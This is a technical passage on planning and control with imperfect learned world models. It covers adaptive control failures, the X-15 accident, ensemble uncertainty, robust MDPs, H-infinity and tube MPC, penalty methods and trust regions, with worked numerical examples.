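Engineers therefore limit how much the controller may change in one round. For linear systems, *Iterative modeling & control design* gives a guarantee. Let b₁ be the old loop's stability margin on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ the distance between the old and the new controller, also from 0 to 1. If δ is smaller than b₁, the new loop is stable and its margin b₂ satisfies

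arcsin b₂ ≥ arcsin b₁ − arcsin δ

If the margin is 0.3 and the change is 0.1, the new margin is at least 0.20. If the change is 0.3 or more, there is no guarantee. The margin b₁ is a property of the real plant, so the engineer has to estimate it from data. No comparable distance exists for planners based on neural networks.

Another way to address the convergence problem is to tune the controller without a model. Iterative feedback tuning uses experiments on the running plant to estimate how the control objective changes with each controller parameter, then takes a gradient step to improve it. The chemical company Solvay used it to tune the temperature control of a distillation column. According to Gevers, six iterations cut the control error by 70%. Without a model there are no model errors to exploit, but each step needs new experiments, which is practical for a controller with a few parameters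 but not for a network with millions.

### Objective mismatch in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem about 30 years later. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues used the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict accurately and then using it to earn reward. They trained 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data covering the whole state space did not earn clearly higher reward.

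They also used an optimizer to change the last layer of one cart-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood of the validation data rose slightly. The missing lag in the control example is the same kind of mismatch, too small to show up in the fitting criterion but large enough to ruin the controller.

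As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave recorded transitions less weight the farther they were from an expert's trajectory. With small datasets, this helped the cart-pole agent learn from fewer samples. However, the method requires a good trajectory in advance, much as the best control experiment requires the best controller. Training only on points very close to the expert's path worsened the results, because the planner sometimes strayed from the path to where the model was unreliable.

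Current world models predict far better than these small networks, which received exact states, but the mismatch persists. On Lu and colleagues' cube task, for example, better predictions did not lead to better plans.

### Training on the planner's own plans

Dataset aggregation (DAgger) is the machine-learning counterpart of closed-loop identification. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011 for policies that imitate an expert. The learner acts, the expert provides the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples. A world model can be trained this way without an expert, because the plant's response to each action is what the model should learn to predict.

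Agrawal and colleagues adapted this idea to gradient planning as online world modeling. They plan with the current model, execute the plan in the simulator, add the true trajectory to the dataset and continue training. Their second method, adversarial world modeling, needs no simulator. For each recorded transition from z to z′ under action a, it looks for small changes to the latent state and the action that increase the prediction error most. It then trains the model to predict the recorded result anyway:

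minimize over f the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

where each entry of δ_z and δ_a has to stay within a set limit. A single gradient step finds the changes well enough, so training needs only about twice the usual number of gradient computations.

The table gives success rates in percent over 50 attempts, with replanning. The last column is for comparison.

| Task | Gradient planning, original DINO-WM | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original DINO-WM |
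|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Online training helped on PointMaze. It made no detectable difference on PushT and Wall, though with 50 attempts a real gain of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Adversarial training raised the success rate on all four tasks. It also raised the success rate of another model, LeWM, from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

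Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the predicted cost, which they computed on PushT for a grid of plans around a demonstrated one. With the original model, the predicted cost had many local minima, and online training left most of them in place. Adversarial training produced a smoother surface with a broad basin around the demonstrated plan. It also narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator, while online training did not.

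This makes sense because a gradient planner follows the slope of the model's error as well as the true slope. Executing a plan corrects the model's prediction for one sequence of actions but does little to constrain how the prediction changes when the actions change slightly. The planner can therefore follow another false slope away from the corrected point. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalizes steep slopes around every recorded transition.

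It does so by teaching the model that somewhat different actions lead to exactly the same result, which is slightly false. Small perturbations do little harm, but in tests on Wall, large perturbations of the latent state significantly lowered success. A task that depends on very precise actions might suffer even at smaller perturbations, because the training can flatten real slopes along with false ones.

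The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. Online training used 6,000 trajectories on PushT and 500 on PointMaze, while adversarial training used the full datasets of about 20,000 and 2,000. On Wall both used 1,920, but adversarial training went through them twice, and the original data contained faulty position labels. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient planning viable, but one pass over a few thousand plans is too little evidence for that. The results do show that training on the planner's own trajectories is not guaranteed to fix gradient planning. Those trajectories may be more useful for a sampling planner, which does not use gradients, but this experiment did not test that.

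### Controllers that adapt at every step

In all these schemes, the model stays fixed while the data are collected. A classical adaptive controller instead changes its parameters at every time step. Gevers identifies this as the main difficulty with adaptive control, because the constant changes make the closed loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear, and the loop's stability is then extremely hard to analyze.

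*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) shows how badly this can go. In the standard form of its counterexample, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1) and wants it to respond like a faster reference system, 3/(s + 3). The controller applies u = k_r·r − k·y, where r is the target and y is the plant's output. If the designer's model were correct, k = 1 and k_r = 1.5 would produce exactly the desired response. The real plant also contains a fast, well-damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). With fixed gains, this component is harmless, because the real loop is stable for any k from 0 up to 17.

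The adaptive rule does not know the right gains and adjusts them from the error e, the plant's output minus the reference system's output. For the feedback gain the rule is

dk/dt = γ·e·y

with a fixed adaptation rate γ. If the plant really is 2/(s + 1), this rule and its counterpart for k_r provably drive the error to zero.

If the target oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, the real plant's output arrives half a cycle late, so no choice of gains can make it match the reference. The product e·y is positive on average, and k keeps rising. Once k is well past 17, the loop is unstable.

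A small disturbance can do the same without an oscillating target. If the target is zero, the reference output is zero too, so e equals y and the rule becomes dk/dt = γy², which means the gain k can only rise. Every disturbance pushes it up a little, and if the disturbances never stop, k eventually passes 17. This slow rise, called parameter drift, can go on for a long time without any visible loss of performance, because a higher gain at first suppresses the disturbances better.

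Bursting is a related failure of controllers that estimate the plant and compute their gains from the estimate. While the loop is quiet, the data determine only some combinations of the parameters, and noise makes the others drift. Eventually the estimate produces a bad controller and the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation excites the plant, which improves the estimate, and the loop settles until the parameters drift too far again. An operator sees the system work well for hours and then oscillate for no apparent reason.

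When the journal version of the counterexample appeared in 1985, the editor noted that it had already spurred years of discussion. Engineers responded by keeping parameters within fixed bounds, pausing adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise, and pulling parameters slowly back toward safe values. According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, finding useful stability margins remained an open problem long after the early 1980s. The thesis offers a solution for a class of linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

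### The X-15 accident

On November 15, 1967, the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The X-15's adaptive controller adjusted its feedback gain without learning a model. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began a small oscillation, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this made the aircraft respond in nearly the same way under almost all aerodynamic conditions, without accurate prior knowledge of its aerodynamics. However, pilot commands and spurious signals could lower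 the gain at the wrong time, and the gain sometimes exceeded the critical value, after which the aircraft's motions diverged.

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to an experiment on board. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip probe began to disturb the electrical system, and this continued for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. The aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin, and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

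Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control. The system was known to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. But Barshi and colleagues also find that the arcing triggered the accident, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) points to electrical and instrument failures as well, and to oversights in the design of the cockpit interface. The evidence therefore supports blaming the adaptive controller for the final oscillation, but not for all the events that led to the dive. The accident is not known to be a case of parameter drift.

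### Letting an agent retrain on its own data

An agent that updates its world model from its own experience is an adaptive controller with millions of parameters and no stability proof. It is safest to update the model in batches. The model, planner and cost function stay fixed while the agent collects data, and a separate copy of the model trains on that data. Each version then stays in use long enough for developers to test it, and a bad update cannot immediately corrupt the data for the next one. Developers who retrain a video model as a policy changes can do the same.

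Some actions during data collection have to be random so that the model can learn what each action does. The training set should keep older data from places the agent no longer visits and exclude data recorded during a sensor or power fault. The designer also has to check the labels independently, because retraining on mislabeled transitions reinforces the error, and a validation set with the same labeling error will not reveal it.

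Before the new model controls anything, the designer should compare it with the old one on the same starts and goals. The comparison should cover the success rate, the adversarial rate, and the range of action strengths and delays that the loop tolerates. An update that raises success from 80% to 84% but halves the tolerable delay is a poor choice for a robot with a slow camera. The designer should set the acceptable limits before seeing the results, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

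Retraining should also stop when it no longer brings a clear gain on fresh problems. Experience with iterative control design suggests that this may happen after only a few rounds, and every further update risks drift for little benefit. If the designer has no simulator or test rig for these comparisons, the agent can still record data, but its model should stay fixed until someone can test the next version.

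## Describing uncertainty and planning against the worst case

Careful data collection reduces a model's errors but never eliminates them, and a planner that follows certainty equivalence ignores those that remain. Robust design replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, the plants that the designer considers possible given the data, and looks for a controller that does acceptably well on all of them. The resulting guarantee covers the real plant only if that plant is in the set, so careful planning helps little if the designer has described the errors badly.

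### Parameter ranges and frequency bounds

The simplest description of uncertainty gives each physical parameter a range, such as a load between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms. It assumes the equations are right and only the numbers in them are uncertain. Engineers can often take the ranges from data sheets, and the resulting sets of possible models are small. But the ranges miss every effect that the equations leave out. In the counterexample by Rohrs and colleagues, a designer who allowed for any gain and any time constant in the assumed plant would still have excluded the real plant, because the equations omitted the fast component that destabilized the loop.

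A frequency-dependent bound, such as Skogestad's for the distillation column, covers omissions of this kind. It allows for every linear plant whose error stays within the bound, including plants with extra lags or short delays. The usual form assumes that the plant is roughly linear and that the error is a stable system. The second assumption fails if the model's output decays slowly while the real output grows slowly, even though the two look almost identical for a while. *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (Zhang, Ukil and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by writing the plant as a ratio of two stable systems and bounding the error in each. One set can then contain both stable and unstable plants.

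Frequency bounds tend to allow plants that cannot occur. For example, if both valves of a column share an air supply, their errors may always have the same sign, but a bound on size alone also allows the errors of opposite sign that caused the problem in Skogestad's simulation. Designing the controller to protect against those errors then reduces its performance.

### Testing the description against data

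Model validation checks such a description against recordings. Suppose an engineer describes a plant as

x′ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

where x is a position, u the action and w everything the model leaves out. Each recorded transition yields a residual, x′ − x − u. A single accurately measured residual of 0.13 falsifies the description. Residuals within the bound can be informative too. If the action is really 10% stronger than modeled, an action of 0.5 leaves a residual of only 0.05, but the residuals rise and fall with the action, and that correlation exposes the error.

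A description may pass the test and still be wrong. The residuals cover only the states and actions in the recording. A generous allowance for noise lets almost any model pass, because the data alone are not enough to separate noise from model error. The test also depends on the recording being correct, so, like the validation loss, it could have missed the faulty Wall labels.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

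Learned models can supply an uncertainty estimate that varies with the state and action. PILCO, for example, uses Gaussian process regression. This method starts from a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs correlate before any data arrive. With the common kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs, one exact measurement leaves a variance of 1 − exp(−d²) at distance d from it. The variance is 0.22 at distance 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

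With the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance in this formula depends only on where the data lie, not on the measured values. It is therefore a good indicator of unfamiliar inputs, but it does not reveal errors close to the data if the true function changes faster than the kernel implies, for instance when a gripper touches a table. The computation time for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, which has mostly confined the method to small problems.

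An ensemble works with networks of any size. The designer trains several of them on the same task, with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *COPlanner*, compute it as the variance across N models,

u(s, a) = Σ ‖fₙ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² / (N − 1)

where f̄ is the average prediction. This assumes that networks short of data make different mistakes. An error that all of them share adds nothing to u.

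*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the algebra of shared errors for groups of models that score an AI system's answers, and the same algebra applies to dynamics models. If each of J members has an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate with strength ρ, the expected values are

disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

squared error of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

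With five members, σ = 1 and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.2. If the errors instead have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the disagreement is ten times smaller, at 0.08, but the squared error is more than four times larger, at 0.92. The ensemble therefore appears more certain even though its predictions are worse. Adding members hardly helps, because the squared error never falls below ρσ², which is 0.9 here.

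Ensemble members make the same errors when they train on the same wrong labels, share an encoder that discards a relevant detail, or model a plant that has changed since training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested the last case. They trained a world model on images from 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Because every member had learned the old speed, the ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

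### How well disagreement tracks error

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, found that ensemble disagreement closely followed the prediction error in a model of a four-legged robot whose state is a list of body measurements. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* examined the released version of that model and also found that disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps ahead, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But the ensemble's spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of the errors lay within one standard deviation, against 68% for a calibrated estimate. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. These are favorable conditions, since the model may have been trained on the recordings used for the audit.

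Part of the shortfall comes from how the ensemble is built. Its five members are output heads on a shared network and have 89% of their parameters in common, so their predictions can differ only in how they use what the shared part encodes. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at every step, which removes any divergence between them. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.

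Each head also predicts its own noise level σ, and the training loss makes that number useless. The loss is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution, whose expected value is

(μ − y)² + σ²

for a predicted mean μ and a true value y. It is smallest at σ = 0, however noisy the robot is. A likelihood loss removes this flaw, but in the audit the predicted noise level was still almost the same for every input.

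Disagreement between predictors is a less dependable sign of error in latent models. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured it across five predictors trained separately on the same image encoder for a simulated running robot. Its rank correlation with prediction error was 0.68 for actions from a policy trained on the task, but 0.03 for random actions, where the signal would be most useful for planning. In a wider test on two other kinds of latent model, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data had improved the ranking for the original predictors, but it slightly lowered the correlations for these two, to 0.76 and 0.39.

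In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent latent model used by Dreamer, a well-known family of agents that learn from images, on four simulated tasks. When a 50-step rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the gap between the predicted and true body positions kept growing. The rollouts appeared to drift toward well-known regions of latent space regardless of what the real body would have done, and they systematically overestimated the reward. A penalty on disagreement cannot discourage such rollouts, because they look familiar.

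### The robust Bellman equation

Once the designer has a set, reinforcement learning can plan against its worst member. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces them with a set of candidate probabilities P(s, a), and the value of a state becomes

V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ P(s, a)} [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

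where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. The agent chooses the action, and then an imaginary opponent chooses the most damaging probabilities in the set.

Suppose a robot can take a long route worth 7 for certain, or a short one worth 10 if it gets through and −50 if it falls. With a 2% chance of falling, the short route is worth 8.8 on average, and a planner that relies on this estimate takes it. If the uncertainty set includes every chance of falling from 0 to 6%, the short route's worst-case average is 6.4, and the robust planner takes the long route. If the set extends only to 4%, the worst-case average is 7.6, and the robust planner takes the short route. The decision changes at 5%, so it depends on how well the designer can justify the upper limit.

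If the real plant belongs to the set, the policy's real value is at least V, because a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value for any one member. This lower bound is often pessimistic because the equation lets the opponent choose separately for every state and action, whereas a real load that is heavy when the robot lifts it is still heavy when the robot brakes. If the opponent's choices must be linked across states and actions, the equation no longer breaks the problem into single steps, and finding the best policy becomes intractable in general.

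With learned models, designers often build the set from an ensemble, as *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) describes. If the set contains only the ensemble's members, the opponent can choose only among mistakes that some member makes. If all five members of an ensemble were trained before the slippery zone existed, they would all predict the old speed, so the worst case in the set would also be the old speed.

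### H-infinity control as a game

H-infinity control applies the same idea to continuous signals. For a plant x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw, Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, write the game as

min over u, max over w of Σ (|y|² − γ²|w|²)

where |y|² is the LQR cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The opponent chooses the disturbance w to make the cost as large as possible, but pays γ² for each unit of |w|². (Here γ is a price and has nothing to do with discounting.) If the plant starts at rest and the controller can keep the sum from rising above zero whatever the opponent does, then the total of |y|² never exceeds γ² times the total of |w|². The loop therefore amplifies no disturbance by more than γ.

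This also protects against model error, because an error acts on the plant like a disturbance w that depends on y. If the loop's gain from w to y is below γ, then by the small-gain theorem the loop stays stable for any stable error whose gain from y to w is at most 1/γ.

For the plant x′ = x + u + w with cost x² + u², the game can be solved by hand. The best action is always u = −Kx, and K grows as γ falls:

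| Price γ | Gain K | Average cost under random noise | Largest amplification | Tolerated mismatch of any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (LQR) | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.67 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| √2 (the limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The parameter γ sets the penalty on disturbances. When γ is infinite, the opponent uses no disturbances and the solution is LQR. When γ is below √2, no controller can keep the worst-case cost bounded. Lowering γ to 2 lets the loop tolerate 15% more mismatch than LQR and raises the average cost by 3%, while lowering it all the way to the √2 limit raises the average cost by 24%.

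Robust control protects against the worst mismatch of a given size, which may not be the one that occurs. If the only error is in the strength of the action, the LQR loop stays stable until the action is 3.2 times as strong as modeled, but the most robust controller in the table fails at twice the modeled strength. An engineer who knows that the motors are the main source of error should define the uncertainty set to reflect that.

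Cui and colleagues also use an older result showing that the same controller minimizes the expected exponential of the cost when w is random. The exponential weights unlucky outcomes heavily, so an agent that minimizes this objective is also robust to model mismatch, at least on linear plants.

### Tube MPC

H-infinity control bounds the amplification of disturbances but does not enforce hard limits, such as the edge of a table. Tube MPC enforces them by planning a path for the undisturbed model and keeping the real plant inside a tube around that path.

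Take x′ = x + u + w again, with |w| at most 0.1 and the requirement that |x| never exceed 1. The planner computes a path z and planned actions v for the model without the disturbance, z′ = z + v. During execution, the controller adds a correction for the gap between the real position and the planned one:

u = v − 0.5(x − z)

Subtracting the two equations shows that the gap e = x − z follows

e′ = 0.5e + w

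Each step halves the old gap and adds at most 0.1. Starting from zero, the gap can never exceed 0.1(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2. If the planner keeps |z| within 0.8, the real position stays within 1 under any allowed disturbance. The correction uses up to 0.1 of the available action, so the planner must reserve that much.

Without the correction, the gap follows e′ = e + w and can grow by 0.1 at every step. After eight steps the bound reaches 0.8, so the plan must stay within |z| ≤ 0.2. After ten steps no room remains. A robust planner that ignores its own future corrections can therefore reject every long plan, even though the actual system would be safe.

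The guarantee depends entirely on the bound for w. A constant disturbance of 0.12 pushes the gap toward 0.24, and a plan that runs along its limit of 0.8 then takes the real plant to 1.04.

To use a tube with a neural network, the designer needs an error bound for every state and action the planner might use, and a correction that provably shrinks the gap. A typical latent model provides neither. The limit |x| ≤ 1 is also hard to express in a latent space, because nobody knows which vectors correspond to a hand over the edge of the table.

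### Penalties and halt states

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, brought this kind of caution to neural dynamics models. Both were designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without further trials. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

MOReL sends any unfamiliar transition to a low-reward halt state that the agent cannot leave. *DT²* (2026) describes implementations of MOReL and MOPO. For MOReL, four networks predict each training transition, and the threshold for "unfamiliar" is their mean disagreement plus a chosen number of standard deviations. For MOPO, the developer trains seven networks, keeps the best five and uses the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. This standard deviation is the network's own estimate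 of its noise, so it is worth checking that the training loss has not driven it to zero.

The robust Bellman equation shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose the model may have put up to a share u of its probability on the wrong next states. The opponent does the most damage by moving that share from the best next state to the worst, which lowers the expected value by at most u(V_max − V_min). Subtracting γ times this amount from the reward is therefore at least as cautious as solving for the minimum, and corresponds to a penalty weight of

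λ = γ(V_max − V_min)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ can be as high as 99. An uncertainty of 1% then cancels a step's whole reward. Few agents would learn anything useful under such a penalty, so developers choose a smaller λ by trial and error and give up the guarantee.

Li and colleagues trained walking policies for the four-legged robot entirely inside the learned model, using several penalty weights. At weights of 0.5 and below, the policies earned high imagined rewards, but testing them on the true dynamics led to collisions or no walking at all. At 2.0 and above, the policies were too cautious. A weight in between produced a policy that walked on the physical robot. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the setup and found the same tradeoff, with a larger weight narrowing the gap between imagined and simulated reward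 but lowering the imagined reward.

The useful range of penalty weights spans less than a factor of four, and tests inside the model can't locate it because the most exploitative policies look best there. The developer has to try several weights on the real robot or in an independent simulator, and some of those trials will be unsafe. The right weight doesn't transfer between models. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the same penalty applied to simulators with larger disagreement led policies to end their imagined episodes at once, because falling over immediately is the best plan when the penalty exceeds the reward at every step. No single weight can correct the released model's estimates, because the spread falls short by a factor that grows along the rollout.

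A planner can apply the penalty while it searches. For each candidate action, Wang and colleagues add up the reward and the penalty over several predicted steps, so the agent can avoid actions that lead into uncertain territory later. When the agent collects real data, they turn the penalty into a bonus that sends the agent to promising places the model predicts poorly, and the new data improves the model. Together, the penalty and the bonus raised performance by 16.9% on simulated control tasks with state measurements and by 9.6% on tasks with images.

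### The worst case in a latent space

Cao and Bansal build their uncertainty set from errors that the robot observes during operation, which an ensemble cannot provide. Their method protects a robot that follows some other policy, using a network that estimates from the latent state how safely the robot can still avoid failure. After every action, it does the following:

1. It encodes the new observation and measures the distance between the resulting latent state and the predicted one.
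2. It sets a radius large enough to have covered most recent errors. If the latest error exceeded the previous radius, the target share rises, and the radius with it.
3. It predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and searches all latent states within that radius for the one with the lowest safety estimate.
4. If that estimate falls below a threshold, the robot carries out a safe action instead.

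When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the set grew, and the car steered away in time. In a test where a physical robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin and the camera images arrived ten frames late, the method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of three alternatives. Each decision took 40 milliseconds instead of 17 or 18, but this was still within the 67 available.

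The method reacts to errors only after they appear, so it cannot prevent a fatal first error. The search for the worst latent state uses gradients, so it may miss the true minimum, and some latent states within the radius may not correspond to any physical state. Capping the radius limits how far the search can go into such states, but it also limits how much error the set can cover.

### The price of caution

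An over-cautious robot can fail to finish its task. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats latent states with high ensemble disagreement as unsafe, much as MOReL does. Cao and Bansal tested this method, among other alternatives to their own, on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, and it had the fewest failures under shifted conditions. But it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and interrupting the task, and the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's own method also left more tasks unfinished once conditions shifted, because the original policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

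Some caution is unavoidable once the encoder is fixed. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent vector. Any rule based only on that vector has to treat the two states alike, so it either allows danger in the unsafe state or blocks safe actions in the safe one. Avoiding this trade-off requires a better encoder rather than a better estimate of uncertainty.

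Worst-case planning can also permanently rule out the best action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot-machine arms. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no pulls of the second. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as high for the second arm as for the first, so a large enough penalty on uncertainty makes the agent always choose the first. Over 100 pulls it wins about 50 times, even if the second arm would have paid out 90 times. An agent that maximizes its average return over the plausible models tries the second arm briefly, then keeps using whichever arm is better.

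Ni and colleagues extended this approach to 33 standard datasets, mostly of simulated control tasks. Without any penalty, it roughly matched the leading cautious methods and set the best known result on seven datasets, using rollouts that often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Good average performance therefore doesn't always require caution. But the method still uses ensemble disagreement to decide where to cut a rollout short, and its agents learn by trying uncertain actions, which is less acceptable for a robot arm next to a person than for a slot machine.

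### What a learned set can guarantee

For linear plants, a guarantee can hold even when the designer learns the set of possible plants from data. Zhang and colleagues estimate the plant from a single noisy recording, derive a bound on the estimation error that holds with high probability, and design a controller for every plant within that bound. With the same probability, the controller stabilizes the real plant. The bound on lost performance shrinks roughly as √(log T / T) for a recording of T steps, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 steps cuts it by a factor of about eight. This works because a linear plant follows the same equations everywhere, so data from one region constrain its behavior in all others.

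A neural network offers no such link between regions. *WOMBET* (2026) proves that planning with an uncertainty penalty maximizes a lower bound on the real return. The proof assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the true model error at every state and action. Errors common to all members violate this assumption, and because they don't show up as disagreement, they can be detected only by comparing the model with the real system.

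Guarantees based on observed errors avoid this assumption, but they are weaker. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not on the number of accidents. For the settings of their simulated arm, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of T steps, with a probability of at least 95%. In an episode of 100 steps, this allows the error to exceed the radius up to 47% of the time. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the method's own interventions can break that condition.

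Learning the bound for a tube weakens the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose the designer takes the largest of 999 recorded residuals as the limit on w. If new residuals come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one exceeds the limit is at most 1 in 1,000. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, that allows about one violation every 20 seconds. A violation may do no harm if the gap is small at the time, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to stay in the tube. The planner also tends to choose actions unlike the recorded ones, so the true rate may be higher.

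For this reason, the designer should test a learned set by executing plans the planner chose and counting how often the real outcome falls inside the set, separately for each number of steps ahead. If a set that should contain 95% of outcomes contains only 60%, it is too small where the planner operates. If the robust planner rejects actions from a solution already demonstrated to be safe, the set is too large to be useful.

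## Limiting the planner's search

A designer who can neither improve the model nor bound its errors can still restrain the planner by giving it less freedom to move the plant, allowing fewer rounds of search, or adding a penalty that tends to be higher for plans that depend on model errors. These safeguards are easy to add, and most leave the world model as it is. However, some work only while the search is weak, because a longer or better search may find plans that satisfy the safeguard and still fail. The designer therefore has to check whether more searching could defeat each safeguard.

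### Penalties and limits on moves

In industrial MPC, the cost function usually contains a penalty on changes in the action:

Σ (y − r)² + ρ Σ (Δu)²

Here y is the predicted output, r the target, Δu the change in the action from one step to the next, and ρ the weight of the penalty. Skogestad's distillation column illustrates the penalty's effect. A controller that inverted the model commanded two flow changes of nearly 40 each to change the top product by 1 and leave the bottom product unchanged, which made the result extremely sensitive to valve errors.

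With ρ = 0.01, the best first move is only 0.98 and 0.53. The model predicts that this move will change the products by 0.40 and 0.48, well short of the target, and valve errors of 20% in opposite directions raise these changes only to 0.66 and 0.80. If the controller keeps moving, measuring the settled column each time, its first move corrects the strong direction almost completely. In the weak direction, each move closes only 1.9% of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 36 moves. The penalty makes the controller slow in this direction, where the result depends on a small difference between two large flows.

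A rate limit sets a hard maximum on Δu. If a valve may travel 2% of its range per minute and the controller gets a measurement every minute, a bad plan can move the valve by only 2% before new information arrives. The limit belongs inside the planner's optimization. If the designer applies it afterwards, the plan includes moves that the valve will not make. But rate limits slow the response to emergencies, and an actuator that lags behind its commands reduces the phase margin.

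A planner cannot directly get around either safeguard by searching more, because both depend only on the actions, not on predictions. But neither safeguard takes into account where the plan leads, so a slow, smooth path can still run into a wall.

### Trust regions

Trust-region methods come from numerical optimization. The planner may change the current plan only within a certain radius. It tries the change on the real system and computes

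ratio = real improvement / predicted improvement

In a common version of the rule, the planner keeps the new plan if the real cost fell. If the ratio is below 0.25, the radius shrinks to a quarter of its size. If the ratio is above 0.75 and the planner used the whole radius, the radius doubles. Otherwise it stays the same.

Suppose a plan has one adjustable number d, now at 0. Changing it really changes the cost by −8d + 12d², but the model predicts −8d + 2d². An unrestrained planner would choose d = 2, where the model predicts an improvement of 8 and the real cost rises by 32. Starting with a radius of 1, the rule leads to these trials:

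| Change tried | Predicted improvement | Real improvement | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | −0.67 | rejected, radius 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.67 | kept, radius unchanged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.63 | −0.25 | −0.15 | rejected, radius 0.0625 |
| 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.18 | kept, radius 0.0156 |

The real optimum, d = 0.333, gains 1.333. The plan now gains 1.328, even though nobody corrected the model.

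The rule works here because the model's slope has the right sign all the way to the optimum. If the slope has the wrong sign, every radius fails and the plan stays where it is, which is safe but brings no improvement. Engineers who optimize chemical plants address this with modifier adaptation. They estimate the plant's slope from small test changes and correct the model's slope before each optimization.

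A stronger search cannot inflate the ratio, because the real improvement is measured on the plant. But every trial must run on the plant, including the first one above, which raised the cost by 4. The method suits a process that repeats the same operation. A robot that meets each situation only once cannot run a second trial unless an accurate simulator can replace the plant.

### Clipping actions and stopping early

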